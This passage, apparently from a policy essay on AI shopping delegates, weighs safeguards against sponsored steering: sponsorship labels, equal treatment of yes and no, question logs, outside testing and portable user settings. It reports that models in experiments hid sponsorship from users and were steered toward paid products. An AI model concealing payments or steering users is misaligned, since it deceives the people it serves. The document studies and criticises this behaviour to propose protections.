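| Equal treatment of consent and refusal | Stops a provider from asking until it gets a yes | Doesn't affect which options appear | EU law covers part of it for personal data; the rest is a proposal |
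| A log of questions and answers | Shows patterns that no single prompt reveals | Few people will read it | Muse's readable files overlap with it; a full log is a proposal |
| Outside testing | Finds steering that users can't see | Results date quickly | Researchers test models; routine tests of live delegates for steering are a proposal |
| User-owned settings | Keep a person's rules when they change provider | The delegate still has to obey them | Providers offer settings inside their own products; portable ones are a proposal |

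Sponsorship labels are the easiest to add, but the book experiment suggests they protect people poorly. Labels and a warning together lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by less than 6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Designers also shouldn't leave labelling to the model, since in the flight experiments GPT-5.1 failed to disclose sponsorship 89 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 98 percent of the time. Ordinary code could add the label whenever a payment is involved.

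Labels may still matter for whether a choice is a person's own. After the experiment, Salvi and colleagues told participants which books were sponsored and let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar instead. About a third had kept the book at first, and this share fell by about 5 points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. So perhaps one in seven of the people in those groups who had kept the book disowned that choice when they learned how it had come about, which is Christman's test of autonomy. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so they apparently hadn't taken the labels in.

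Whether a delegate treats yes and no equally is easier to check. EU data protection law already requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, though this rule covers the use of personal data, not purchases. A delegate could apply the same principle to every question it asks, so that saying no takes as many taps as saying yes and a refusal lasts at least as long as a consent.

A log would show whether it does. Ines would learn more from a line such as "Asked to share purchase history six times: five refusals, one yes at 11.40 p.m." than from any of the six prompts. The log should also record which suggestions somebody paid for and which questions she never answered. The log would itself be sensitive, so she should be able to delete it.

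Outside testers can find patterns that one household can't, because they can compare users. The method of Priyanshu and colleagues would adapt well. Testers could invent two users who are identical except that one accepts an offer and the other refuses it, then count how often the delegate asks each of them again. Testers should examine shops as well as providers. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of shopping agents, sponsored placement on a shop's pages reduced one GPT-5.6 agent's rate of choosing the best product from 100 to 63.3 percent. The agent never bought one inferior product in 60 tries, but bought it in 48 of 60 when the product had a sponsored slot.

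User-controlled settings may offer the most protection for the least effort. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated experiments on sponsored recommendations with 12 models and found that a user instruction of about thirty tokens removed the sponsorship effect in all of them. The instruction didn't solve the problem of harmful sponsored products, such as predatory loans. It also helps only people who know to write it, which is a good reason to save it once as a setting that applies to every request.

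Ines should be able to take these settings with her if she changes provider. EU law gives people a right to move data they have provided, but generally not what a company has inferred about them. A new delegate could rebuild the guess about Thai food from her receipts within a day, but it couldn't rebuild her refusals, so they are the most important thing to include in a portable file.
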